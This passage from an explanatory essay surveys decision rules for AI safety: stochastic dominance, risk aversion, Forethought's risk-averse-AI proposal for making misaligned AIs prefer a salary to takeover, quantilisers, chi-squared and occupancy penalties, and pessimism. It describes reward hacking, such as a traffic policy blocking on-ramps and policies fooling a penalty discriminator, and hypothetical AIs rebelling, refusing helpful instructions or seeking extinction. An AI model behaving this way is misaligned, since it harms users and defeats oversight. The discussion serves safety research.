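On its own, the rule seems too weak to be useful. A 50% chance of 3 and a 50% chance of 0 doesn't dominate a sure 1, because the sure option is more likely to pay at least 1. But an agent usually cares about more than what a single choice pays. Someone choosing a retirement fund cares about their total wealth at 65, which also depends on other savings whose future value they don't know. Tarsney calls uncertainty of this kind "background uncertainty" and assumes that it is independent of the choice.

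Suppose the background can add or subtract value, and that the chance of a gain above x and the chance of a loss above x are both ½ × e^(−x/s). The scale s is the average size of the gain or loss. With s at 5, the even chance of 3 is better at every level:

| Chance of a total above | Sure 1 | Even chance of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| −10 | 94.5% | 94.8% |
| 1 | 50.0% | 53.7% |
| 10 | 8.3% | 9.5% |

The gamble dominates once s is above about 2.1, so an agent that follows Tarsney's rule must take it. Tarsney proves that an option with a higher expected payoff will generally come to dominate if there is enough background uncertainty of a suitable kind.

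Improbable prizes need much more of it. With the same background, an act that costs c can dominate refusing only if its chance of paying off is at least

1 − e^(−c/s),

which is close to c/s when the cost is much smaller than the scale. This holds however large the prize is, because a vast prize that almost never arrives does little to reduce the chance of a low total. If the cost is 1,000 and s is a million, the chance must be at least about one in 1,000. The agent can take good bets on ordinary terms and refuse the mugger, with no bound on utility and no cut-off for probabilities.

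The shape of the background distribution matters as well as its width. If it is normal, the even chance of 3 never dominates the sure 1, because the probability of very low totals falls so quickly that a certain gain of 1 always does more to prevent them. Tarsney's result therefore depends on tails that shrink no faster than an exponential.

His theory also gives a designer only limited help. It permits an AI to refuse the mugger but doesn't require it to, so an AI that followed only this rule might still pay. An agent that cares about all the value in the universe may also have an enormous s. If s is 10²⁰ lives, the theory can require the agent to sacrifice one life for a one-in-10¹⁵ chance of saving a vast number. The AI's beliefs about distant galaxies would then affect whether it took the gamble, much as beliefs about ancient Egypt can affect an agent with bounded utility. Tarsney defends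 this dependence, but it would make the AI hard to predict.

### Two meanings of risk aversion

Expected utility theory explains caution with a concave utility function, in which each extra unit of payoff adds less utility than the last. A concave function protects against the mugger only if it is also bounded.

The philosopher Lara Buchak separates an agent's attitude to risk from how much it values outcomes. In her risk-weighted theory, a function r adjusts the probabilities, so a chance p of a prize y, and otherwise nothing, is worth r(p) × u(y). If r(p) is p², an even chance counts as one quarter. A one-in-a-trillion chance counts as 10⁻²⁴, so a mugger who asks for 1,000 units must promise more than 10²⁷ units instead of 10¹⁵, which he can easily do by adding 12 zeros to the promise. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, a risk-weighted agent is still reckless if its utility is unbounded.

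Some machine-learning methods use a stricter form of caution called conditional value at risk (CVaR), which scores an option by the average of its worst outcomes, such as the worst tenth. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that trains one language model to follow whatever level of caution its user sets, without retraining for each level. A system that considered only the worst tenth of outcomes would refuse to pay for a one-in-a-trillion chance of any prize, because in all of those outcomes it would pay and win nothing. But it would also prefer a sure $1 to an 85 per cent chance of $1 million. It would also give a rare loss ten times the weight it has in an ordinary average, which would make threats more effective.

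### Should developers train AIs to be risk-averse?

Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) proposes a bounded utility function for a different purpose. Forethought, a research organisation, wants AIs with unintended goals to prefer a modest salary to an attempt at taking over the world. It recommends training them to approximate

u(w) = 1 − e^(−α × w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars, including the present value of its future pay, and α sets how risk-averse it is. With α at 0.01, an extra dollar adds little once the AI has a few hundred.

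Suppose the AI thinks a rebellion has a 50 per cent chance of succeeding and leaves it with nothing if it fails. Suppose it also gives humans a 51 per cent chance of keeping their promise to pay for cooperation. A successful rebellion has a utility of at most 1, so the payment x has to satisfy

0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) > 0.5.

About $394 is enough, which Forethought converts to a wage of roughly 10 cents a day. A risk-neutral AI in the same position would want about 98 per cent of the universe. If α were one in a million, the payment would rise to about $3.94 million, but the AI would be nearly risk-neutral about gambles of around $1,000. Making α too large is also dangerous, because an extremely cautious AI might steal $10 with near certainty instead of working for a larger but less certain payment.

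The proposal would also make an AI very hard to bribe with promises. An AI with this utility function pays c dollars for a chance at some prize only if the chance is above 1 − e^(−α × c). With α at 0.01, it won't give a mugger $5 unless his promise has more than a 4.9 per cent chance of coming true. The rules differ widely in the chance they require before an agent gives up 1,000 for some sufficiently large prize:

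| Rule | Chance must be above |
|---|---|
| Expected utility, no upper bound | 0 |
| Risk-weighted utility with r(p) = p², no upper bound | 0 |
| Ignore probabilities up to one in a million, no upper bound | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected utility with a bound of one million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Average of the worst tenth of outcomes | 9 in 10 |
| Forethought's function with α = 0.01, cost in dollars | 99.99% |

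Forethought's utility function has no lower bound and falls ever faster as losses grow, so an AI that uses it is very vulnerable to a mugger who threatens losses, though nearly immune to one who promises rewards. If the AI had $5,000, it would pay up to about $2,237 to remove a one-in-a-trillion chance of losing it all, whereas a risk-neutral agent would pay less than a millionth of a cent.

Forethought gives a similar example of an AI that wants blue paperclips and dislikes red ones. The AI gives up a near-certainty of any number of blue paperclips to avoid a one-in-100-million chance of 2,000 red ones. An AI that cared only about human welfare in this way might refuse instructions that would help people greatly, or even try to make humanity extinct to prevent something worse. Forethought therefore advises against combining the function with unrestricted maximisation of welfare.

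It prefers this function partly because the AI's existing wealth doesn't change its choices between gambles. The AI therefore won't take bigger risks as it gets richer, and trainers can check its choices without knowing how much it thinks it has. The function would also avoid the simplest version of the ancient Egypt problem, in which the past contributes a fixed amount, if it were applied to total value in the world. It does this by having no lower limit on utility. As a result, if losses unrelated to the AI's choice can be large enough often enough, the expected utility of every option is minus infinity and the AI can't compare them.

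Nobody knows whether AIs trained on small gambles would stay cautious about a real chance to take power. Forethought reports initial experiments by Zhang and colleagues in which risk aversion learned at low stakes carried over substantially, though imperfectly, to astronomically high ones. It also cites work in which 32 training examples were enough to make GPT-4o choose cautiously between gambles. These results are encouraging, but they concern stated choices about hypothetical gambles, and a model might act less cautiously when the opportunity is real.

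The scheme also relies on the AI judging its chances accurately. Suppose an AI compares a thousand plans for rebellion that each have a 30 per cent chance of success, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The plan that looks best will appear to have about a 62 per cent chance. If the AI thinks it has only a 51 per cent chance of being paid, no salary will persuade it to cooperate, even though it is much more likely to be paid than to succeed in rebelling.

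### Do the remedies correct errors?

A bound on estimated value can correct some errors if it is close to the highest possible true value. Suppose an agent compares a million options with true values spread evenly between 0 and 10 and unbiased errors that follow the 1/x² power law. Without a bound, its choice is no better than random, with an average true value of about 5. If the designers cap every estimate at 10, about 42,000 options tie for first place. Their true values average 7.7, because a better option needs a smaller positive error to reach the cap.

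With a cap of 100, however, the average falls back to about 5.2. Capping also works badly when the worst options have the largest errors. If a reward model gives a worthless string a score of a million, clipping the score to 10 removes most of the reward for producing the string occasionally, but a system that can produce it every time still gets the highest possible score. And a cap doesn't correct ordinary errors that leave scores within it.

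A probability cut-off excludes only outcomes that the agent considers unlikely, so it doesn't help when the agent is confident in a wrong score. Even its protection against muggers weakens when the agent has many offers to assess. Suppose a thousand strangers each have a one-in-a-billion chance of keeping their promise, and the agent's estimates of these chances are typically wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. If the errors are independent and lognormal, with that factor as one standard deviation, there is about a 74 per cent chance that at least one estimate exceeds one in a million. An agent with unbounded utility and a cut-off at that level will then pay that stranger if the promised prize is large enough.

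Stochastic dominance doesn't correct errors in the agent's probabilities and payoffs either, because it takes them as given. An option that the agent has overrated can appear to dominate a better one.

Risk aversion helps when the agent knows which estimates are noisy. In Yudkowsky's example, the five bad actions had by far the noisiest estimates, and an agent that took the action with the highest estimate chose a bad action about 90 per cent of the time. Forethought's form of utility function, applied to the value of the actions, subtracts α/2 times the variance of the error from each estimate. If α is 0.01, this lowers the estimates of the bad actions by 50, and the agent chooses a bad action about 68 per cent of the time. If α is 0.05, it lowers them by 250, and the rate falls to about 1 per cent.

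This penalty depends only on how noisy the estimate is. A risk-averse agent with α at 0.05 would subtract the same 250 from a noisy estimate of an action really worth 200, and would usually reject it. Shrinkage instead moves a noisy estimate towards what the agent already believes about such actions, so it can raise an estimate that is too low.

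## Can a system be built to optimise less hard?

A system that always takes the highest-scoring action is exposed to the largest error its search can reach. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed in 2015 that a system should instead pick at random from the actions that score well. She called such a system a quantiliser. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it, a quantiliser needs a proxy utility U, a fraction q, and a base distribution γ that says how likely each action would be without any optimisation. For example, γ could describe what a person would do in the same position. The quantiliser then chooses in three steps:

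1. Rank the possible actions by U.
2. Go down the ranking until the actions passed have a combined probability of q under γ.
3. Pick one of those actions at random, keeping their relative probabilities from γ.

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) defines the cut-off in step 2 as the lowest score that a random draw from γ exceeds with probability at most q.

Suppose people steer a robot by joystick and make coffee in half their attempts. If U measures success, a quantiliser with q = 0.25 picks from the best quarter of those attempts, so it always makes coffee, and in a way that a person might. With q = 1 it imitates people, and as q approaches zero it behaves more and more like a maximiser.

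### Where the guarantee comes from

The actions that survive step 2 have a total probability of q, so step 3 multiplies each one's probability by 1/q. Every other action's probability drops to zero. If Q(a) is the probability that the quantiliser takes action a, then Q(a) ≤ γ(a)/q for every action. Now let c(a) be any cost that U leaves out, as long as it is never negative. Multiplying by c(a) and adding up over the actions gives

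Σ Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × Σ γ(a) × c(a).

The quantiliser's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. With q = 0.01, if people's actions cause $5 of unmeasured damage on average, the quantiliser's actions cause at most $500 on average. A disaster that people would bring about one time in a million has at most a one in 10,000 chance of happening with the quantiliser. The quantiliser reaches these limits only if all the harmful actions are among the top 1 per cent. The limits hold even if the designers don't know what the costs are.

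No other rule can achieve a better trade-off of this kind. *When to use quantilization* explains that if a rule makes some action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under γ, all of the hidden cost might lie in that action. Among the rules that stay within the cap, the quantiliser has the highest expected proxy score, because it gives the best-scoring actions as much probability as the cap allows. For instance, best-of-100 sampling has the same cap as a quantiliser with q = 0.01, but if scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its average score is 0.990, compared with 0.995 for the quantiliser.

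### Why the cap stops a rare gamble

A limit on KL divergence doesn't prevent the earlier gamble on power-law scores. In that example, the policy raised the chance of a score above a million from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁵, which added 15 to its average score but produced a divergence of only 0.0003 nats.

The gamble makes those scores 10¹³ times as likely. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 can make them at most 100 times as likely, which adds about 10⁻¹⁰ to its average score. The quantiliser's average score is about 7, and nearly all of that comes from scores common enough for a person checking samples to see. But its KL divergence is ln 100, or 4.6 nats, which is more than 10,000 times that of the gamble, so a low KL divergence is weak evidence that a policy is safe from extreme errors.

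The cap doesn't fix a bad proxy. A quantiliser keeps only outcomes with high proxy scores, which is the kind of selection Kwa and colleagues analysed in their theorems on thresholds. They note that it could describe an agent that takes random acceptable actions. If true value is normal with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the independent errors follow the 1/x³ power law, a quantiliser gets an average true value of about 1.3 with q at 10 per cent, 0.7 at 1 per cent and 0.3 at 0.1 per cent. The mildest of the three does best, although its proxy scores are the lowest.

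### Choosing q

The right setting depends on how much hidden loss the base distribution carries. Call its expected hidden loss k. The quantiliser's expected true value is then at least its average proxy score minus k/q. If proxy scores under the base are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the top fraction q averages 10 − 5q, so the guarantee is

10 − 5q − k/q.

With k = 0.05, the best choice is q = 0.1, which guarantees 9. Plain imitation guarantees only 4.95. Choosing q = 0.01 also guarantees only 4.95, because the potential loss grows to 5. If k is really 0.5, however, q = 0.1 and imitation both guarantee 4.5.

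Designers can't see k directly. When they lower q from 0.1 to 0.01, they see the average proxy score rise from 9.5 to 9.95, while the possible loss rises tenfold. *Embedded Agency* (2019) criticises q as a knob that seems to improve performance until the system fails, possibly without warning.

The guarantee also assumes that the hidden effects are all losses. Suppose half of the base's actions bring a hidden gain of a million and the other half a hidden loss of a million. The average is zero, but a quantiliser with q = 0.5 might keep only the losses. *when to use quantilization* concludes that if hidden gains and losses are both unlimited, only imitation has a guarantee. If losses have a known limit, ordinary maximisation can be the better choice, since it loses no more than that limit.

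### What a quantiliser can't fix

*Embedded Agency* compares quantilising to taking an apple at random from a large heap with one rotten apple in it. This is very likely safe, even if nobody has checked any particular apple, whereas a maximiser might choose only among rotten ones. But the argument depends on how rare catastrophic actions are in the base distribution. If one in 200 of the base's actions is catastrophic and all of those score in the top 1%, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 takes a catastrophic action half the time.

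It is also unclear where a trustworthy base distribution would come from. A system could learn one from people's recorded behaviour, but the learned model will be wrong about some rare actions. People also have little experience of many situations in which an advanced system would be useful.

A quantiliser can also become unsafe when it is used repeatedly. Suppose a disaster requires ten particular moves in a row, each of which people make 1 per cent of the time, so that the whole sequence has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ under the base distribution. If each move happens to be the top-scoring 1 per cent at its step, a quantiliser that chooses step by step makes all ten, and the disaster is certain. Quantilising over complete ten-move plans would keep its probability to at most 10⁻¹⁸, but good complete plans are much rarer than good single moves, so the system would accomplish less. *Quantilal Control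 for Finite MDPs* extends the method to repeated decisions and gives a polynomial-time algorithm, so it is not much harder to compute than ordinary optimisation. The extension assumes that costs are independent, an assumption the ten-move disaster would presumably violate.

A looser rule that accepts any sufficiently good action has another weakness, because building a maximiser is a very effective way to get a good enough result. MIRI suggests that a quantiliser may avoid this because people rarely build maximisers, so the action would be rare in the base. That is plausible if the base is drawn from ordinary office work, but less so if it is drawn from AI research. *Embedded Agency* adds that a quantiliser has no special reason to pass on its rule when it improves itself or builds another agent.

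### Chi-squared penalties

Developers who train a policy with a penalty can get some of the protection of a cap by replacing KL divergence with chi-squared divergence. For a new policy P and a base policy Q, this is

χ²(P‖Q) = Σ Q(x) × (P(x)/Q(x) − 1)².

Chi-squared divergence squares the probability ratio, so it heavily penalises multiplying the probability of a rare action. The gamble that has a KL divergence of 0.0003 nats has a chi-squared divergence of about 100 million.

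To see how this limits the gain in average score, let L be the ratio P/Q and let μ be the average of U under the base policy. The gain is

E_P[U] − μ = E_Q[(L − 1) × (U − μ)].

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares. The average of (L − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, and the average of (U − μ)² is the variance of U under the base policy, so

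gain ≤ √(χ² × variance).

The same bound applies to the error X. If the errors have a standard deviation of 2 under the base policy and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, optimisation can raise the average error by at most 1. A policy whose proxy score has risen by 1.5 must then have gained at least 0.5 in true value. Unlike the theorems on thresholds, the bound doesn't require the error to be independent of true value. But developers need a reliable estimate of the variance, which can be hard to get because a sample may miss the rare errors that contribute most to it.

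The bound gives no limit if the variance is infinite, so a policy can again gain by betting on improbable, extreme scores. Suppose scores follow a power law in which the chance of exceeding x is 1/x¹·⁵. The average score is 3, but the variance is infinite. With chi-squared divergence held to about 1, a policy can raise the chance of a score above 10¹² from 10⁻¹⁸ to 10⁻⁹, which adds about 3,000 to its average. Aiming for scores above 10¹⁶ adds about 30,000, and higher targets add more, without limit. A quantiliser with q = 0.01 would average about 65, because its cap limits the average whenever the base average is finite.

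*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) adds a chi-squared penalty to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a common method for training a language model on human preferences without a separate reward model. The resulting method, χPO, changes one line of DPO and combines the new penalty with a KL penalty. If rewards lie between 0 and R, and β is the strength of the penalty, the best policy under χPO makes a reply at most about 1 + R/β times as likely as before. With a KL penalty alone, the limit is about e^(R/β). For R = 1 and β = 0.05, the limit is about 21 under χPO and about 485 million with the KL penalty alone.

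One of their examples shows how the mixed penalty limits the effect of an error in the reward model. A safe reply worth ½ makes up half of the base policy's output. A bad reply worth 0 is so rare that it never appears in the training data, and the reward model wrongly gives it a 1. If the base policy gives the bad reply one time in 2,000 and β is 0.05, the best policy under a KL penalty gives it about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 0.5 per cent under the mixed penalty.

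Huang and colleagues also trained a language model with 1 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4o compare its summaries with a baseline. The table gives the percentage that the trained model won:

| β | Passes through the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5 | 55.8 |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1 | 50.3 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6 | 14.7 |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8 | 3.4 |
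| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6 | 0.5 |

In the top row, which is the usual setting for DPO, the difference is within the noise. Chi-squared regularisation barely improved the best result, but it prevented a collapse when training was too long or the penalty too weak, which is useful to a developer who doesn't know when to stop training. The tests are preliminary, with one small model and three runs per setting. The accompanying guarantee concerns errors that come from having too little data, so it wouldn't cover a mistake that the human raters make consistently.

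### Penalising where a policy ends up

When a system acts over many steps, a penalty on changes to its individual actions can miss a large change in outcomes. In a simulator of diabetes treatment, a policy that gives slightly less insulin each time than the base policy differs little from it in any single action, but the patient's glucose eventually goes far outside the healthy range. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) therefore compare policies by their occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and what it does there. They prove that, in general, almost no penalty on action probabilities alone can guarantee an improvement in true reward.

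Their guarantee for occupancy measures starts from a proxy that has a correlation r with the true reward over the base policy's behaviour. Let g be the gain in proxy reward, in units of its standard deviation under the base policy. In the same kind of units, the gain in true reward is at least

(1/r) × (g − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

If r is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 guarantees some true gain. A proxy gain of 0.8 guarantees a true gain of 0.25.

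Laidlaw and colleagues tested the idea in five environments. In a diabetes simulator, the proxy puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. In a traffic simulator, the proxy is average speed, and a policy that maximises it blocks the on-ramps so that cars already on the motorway can move freely. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, at the penalty strength that worked best for each method. Traffic and glucose rewards are in thousands.

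| Training | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
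| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | – | 8.54 |

The chatbot has no separate occupancy results because it gives a single reply, for which the two kinds of penalty are the same.

In the glucose simulator, basing the penalty on occupancy instead of actions mattered much more than choosing chi-squared over KL, and penalties on actions brought no improvement over the base policy. In the pandemic simulator, a KL penalty on states alone scored best of all, at −10.24. Kwa and colleagues point out that their KL result also applies to occupancy measures, so a KL penalty on occupancy could still fail if the errors had heavy tails.

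The best penalty on states and actions recovered about 85 per cent of the possible improvement in traffic and glucose, but only 11 per cent in the pandemic simulator. These figures somewhat overstate what a real developer would achieve, since the developer would have to choose the strength of the penalty without seeing the true reward. However, Laidlaw and colleagues find that chi-squared and occupancy penalties work over a wider range of strengths.

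Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, train the policy against the worst reward function that has a correlation of r with the proxy. They solve for that worst case exactly, which gives a guaranteed true gain of

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²).

In the example above, this guarantees 0.28 instead of 0.25. Both formulas become positive when g² exceeds (1 − r²) × χ², so the newer one guarantees larger improvements over the base policy, but for the same set of policies. Liu and colleagues report that, across five environments, their method achieved better worst-case returns than that of Laidlaw and colleagues. This is largely to be expected, because their method optimises the worst case. They also report higher average rewards and less variation over a large range of correlations, which is better evidence that the method helps.

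### Choosing by a low estimate

Training against the worst plausible reward is a form of pessimism, in which an agent ranks its options by a low estimate of their value. This estimate can be the lowest score from several separately trained reward models. Suppose five models give a plain answer scores of 5, 6, 6, 6 and 7, and give an unusual answer scores of 2, 7, 9, 12 and 20. The unusual answer has the higher average, 10 against 6, but its lowest score is 2, so a pessimistic agent chooses the plain answer. That choice is better by 5 if the true values are 6 for the plain answer and 1 for the unusual one, but worse by 3 if the unusual answer is really worth 9.

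Pessimism is most valuable when the models' errors are independent and heavy-tailed. Suppose there are a million options and a single model whose errors exceed x with probability 1/x². The largest error is then around 1,000. If each option instead gets the lowest score from five such models, its error exceeds x only when all five models' errors do, which has probability 1/x¹⁰. The largest error is then about 4.

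If all five models share an error, that protection disappears. Suppose the human raters tend to be impressed by confident falsehoods, so every model overrates such answers by about 4. A false answer worth 2 then scores about 6 with each model, and because the models agree, the pessimist overrates it too. Thomas Coste and colleagues found in 2023 that conservative use of an ensemble nearly eliminated overoptimisation in best-of-n sampling. But in the same year Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduce reward hacking without eliminating it, because all the models can make similar mistakes. Ensembles whose members had been pretrained separately did better than those whose members differed only in their final training.

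In offline reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed record of past behaviour, the low estimate usually depends on how much evidence there is. If one action earned 5 on average over 10,000 trials and another earned 9 over four trials, and single rewards have a standard deviation of 10, the standard errors are 0.1 and 5. Subtracting two standard errors gives 4.8 and −1, so the agent takes the well-tested action. Huang and colleagues explain that, in theory, a pessimistic learner can do nearly as well as any policy that the data cover well, whereas a learner that uses its estimates unadjusted needs data that cover every policy it might consider.

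Quantilising is also pessimistic in this sense. *Infrafunctions and Robust Optimization* treats a quantiliser as an agent that maximises its worst-case score over a set of utility functions. These functions cover every way the base distribution would allow the hidden loss to be distributed across actions. Spreading probability over many actions gives the best worst-case score.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter described an idealised pessimistic agent in 2020. It takes its models of the world in order of probability, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability passes a threshold. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case reward over those models. It sometimes defers to a mentor, such as a human, and learns from what the mentor does. Cohen and Hutter prove that a sufficiently pessimistic agent will, with high probability, never cause a kind of event that has never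 happened before, and that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor. The proof assumes that the true world is among the agent's models, and no real computer could run the agent as defined.

Such an agent wouldn't pay Pascal's mugger for a promise, because the worst case is that the mugger is lying. It would also ignore most threats, because a model in which the mugger has magic powers is too improbable to be in its set. But if the threshold is high enough to include that model, the agent treats the threat as certain.

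### Stopping early and aiming for a target

Jacek Karwowski and colleagues proposed in 2023 that training should stop before further optimisation of the proxy could reduce the true reward. They represent each policy as a point, given by its occupancy measure, and each reward function as a direction in which reward increases. Suppose designers know that the true reward's direction is within 30 degrees of the proxy's. Training starts by moving straight along the proxy's direction, which must also increase the true reward. When it reaches the edge of the set of achievable policies, it must turn and follow that edge. If the new path is 70 degrees from the proxy's direction, it could be 100 degrees from the true reward's, and following it would then reduce the true reward. Their method therefore stops once the path is more than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction. If the proxy was accurate,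 stopping gives up any reward that further training would have gained.

Jobst Heitzig and colleagues have designed agents that aim for a target instead of a maximum. If one action leads to an expected total of 2 and another to 10, and the target is 5, the agent takes the better action with a probability of 3/8. It then sets itself a suitable target for the next step. Such an agent has no reason to search for extreme scores, but it can still use them. If it mistakenly scores a worthless action at a million, and doing nothing scores 0, it can reach an expected total of 5 by taking that action with a probability of five in a million, while nearly always achieving nothing. The designers therefore need further criteria to choose among the many ways of reaching a target.

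### Will the search find flaws in the safeguard?

All these methods define mildness by some formula, and a strong enough search may satisfy the formula in a way that nobody intended. For example, Laidlaw and colleagues can't calculate the occupancy penalty directly, so they train a second network to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the base policy's. The policy then scores higher by finding behaviour that this network mistakes for the base policy's. Optimising the proxy and the penalty together selects for errors in both. Liu and colleagues find that the trained policy's robustness depends heavily on accurate estimates of occupancy.

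A quantiliser answers part of this objection because it samples from the base distribution and doesn't search it for mistakes. Suppose people would take some dangerous action one time in a billion, but the system's model of human behaviour assigns it a probability of one in 10,000. With q = 0.01, the quantiliser takes the action with a probability of at most 1 per cent. This limit is 100,000 times higher than the designers expected, but the risk is still bounded by how often the faulty model produces the action. A maximiser that only subtracted a penalty for unusual actions could find the same flaw and take the action every time.

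The cap restricts good results as much as bad ones. If a person has a one-in-a-billion chance of proposing a working design for some drug, a quantiliser with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10-million chance. Making q smaller raises the limits on the probability of success and of disaster by the same factor. *when to use quantilization* therefore recommends the method only for tasks where doing somewhat better than a human demonstrator is enough, and says that experiments are needed to show whether any important tasks are like that. Developers who want much better results would need a base distribution in which good actions are already more common, such as one drawn from the work of experts.
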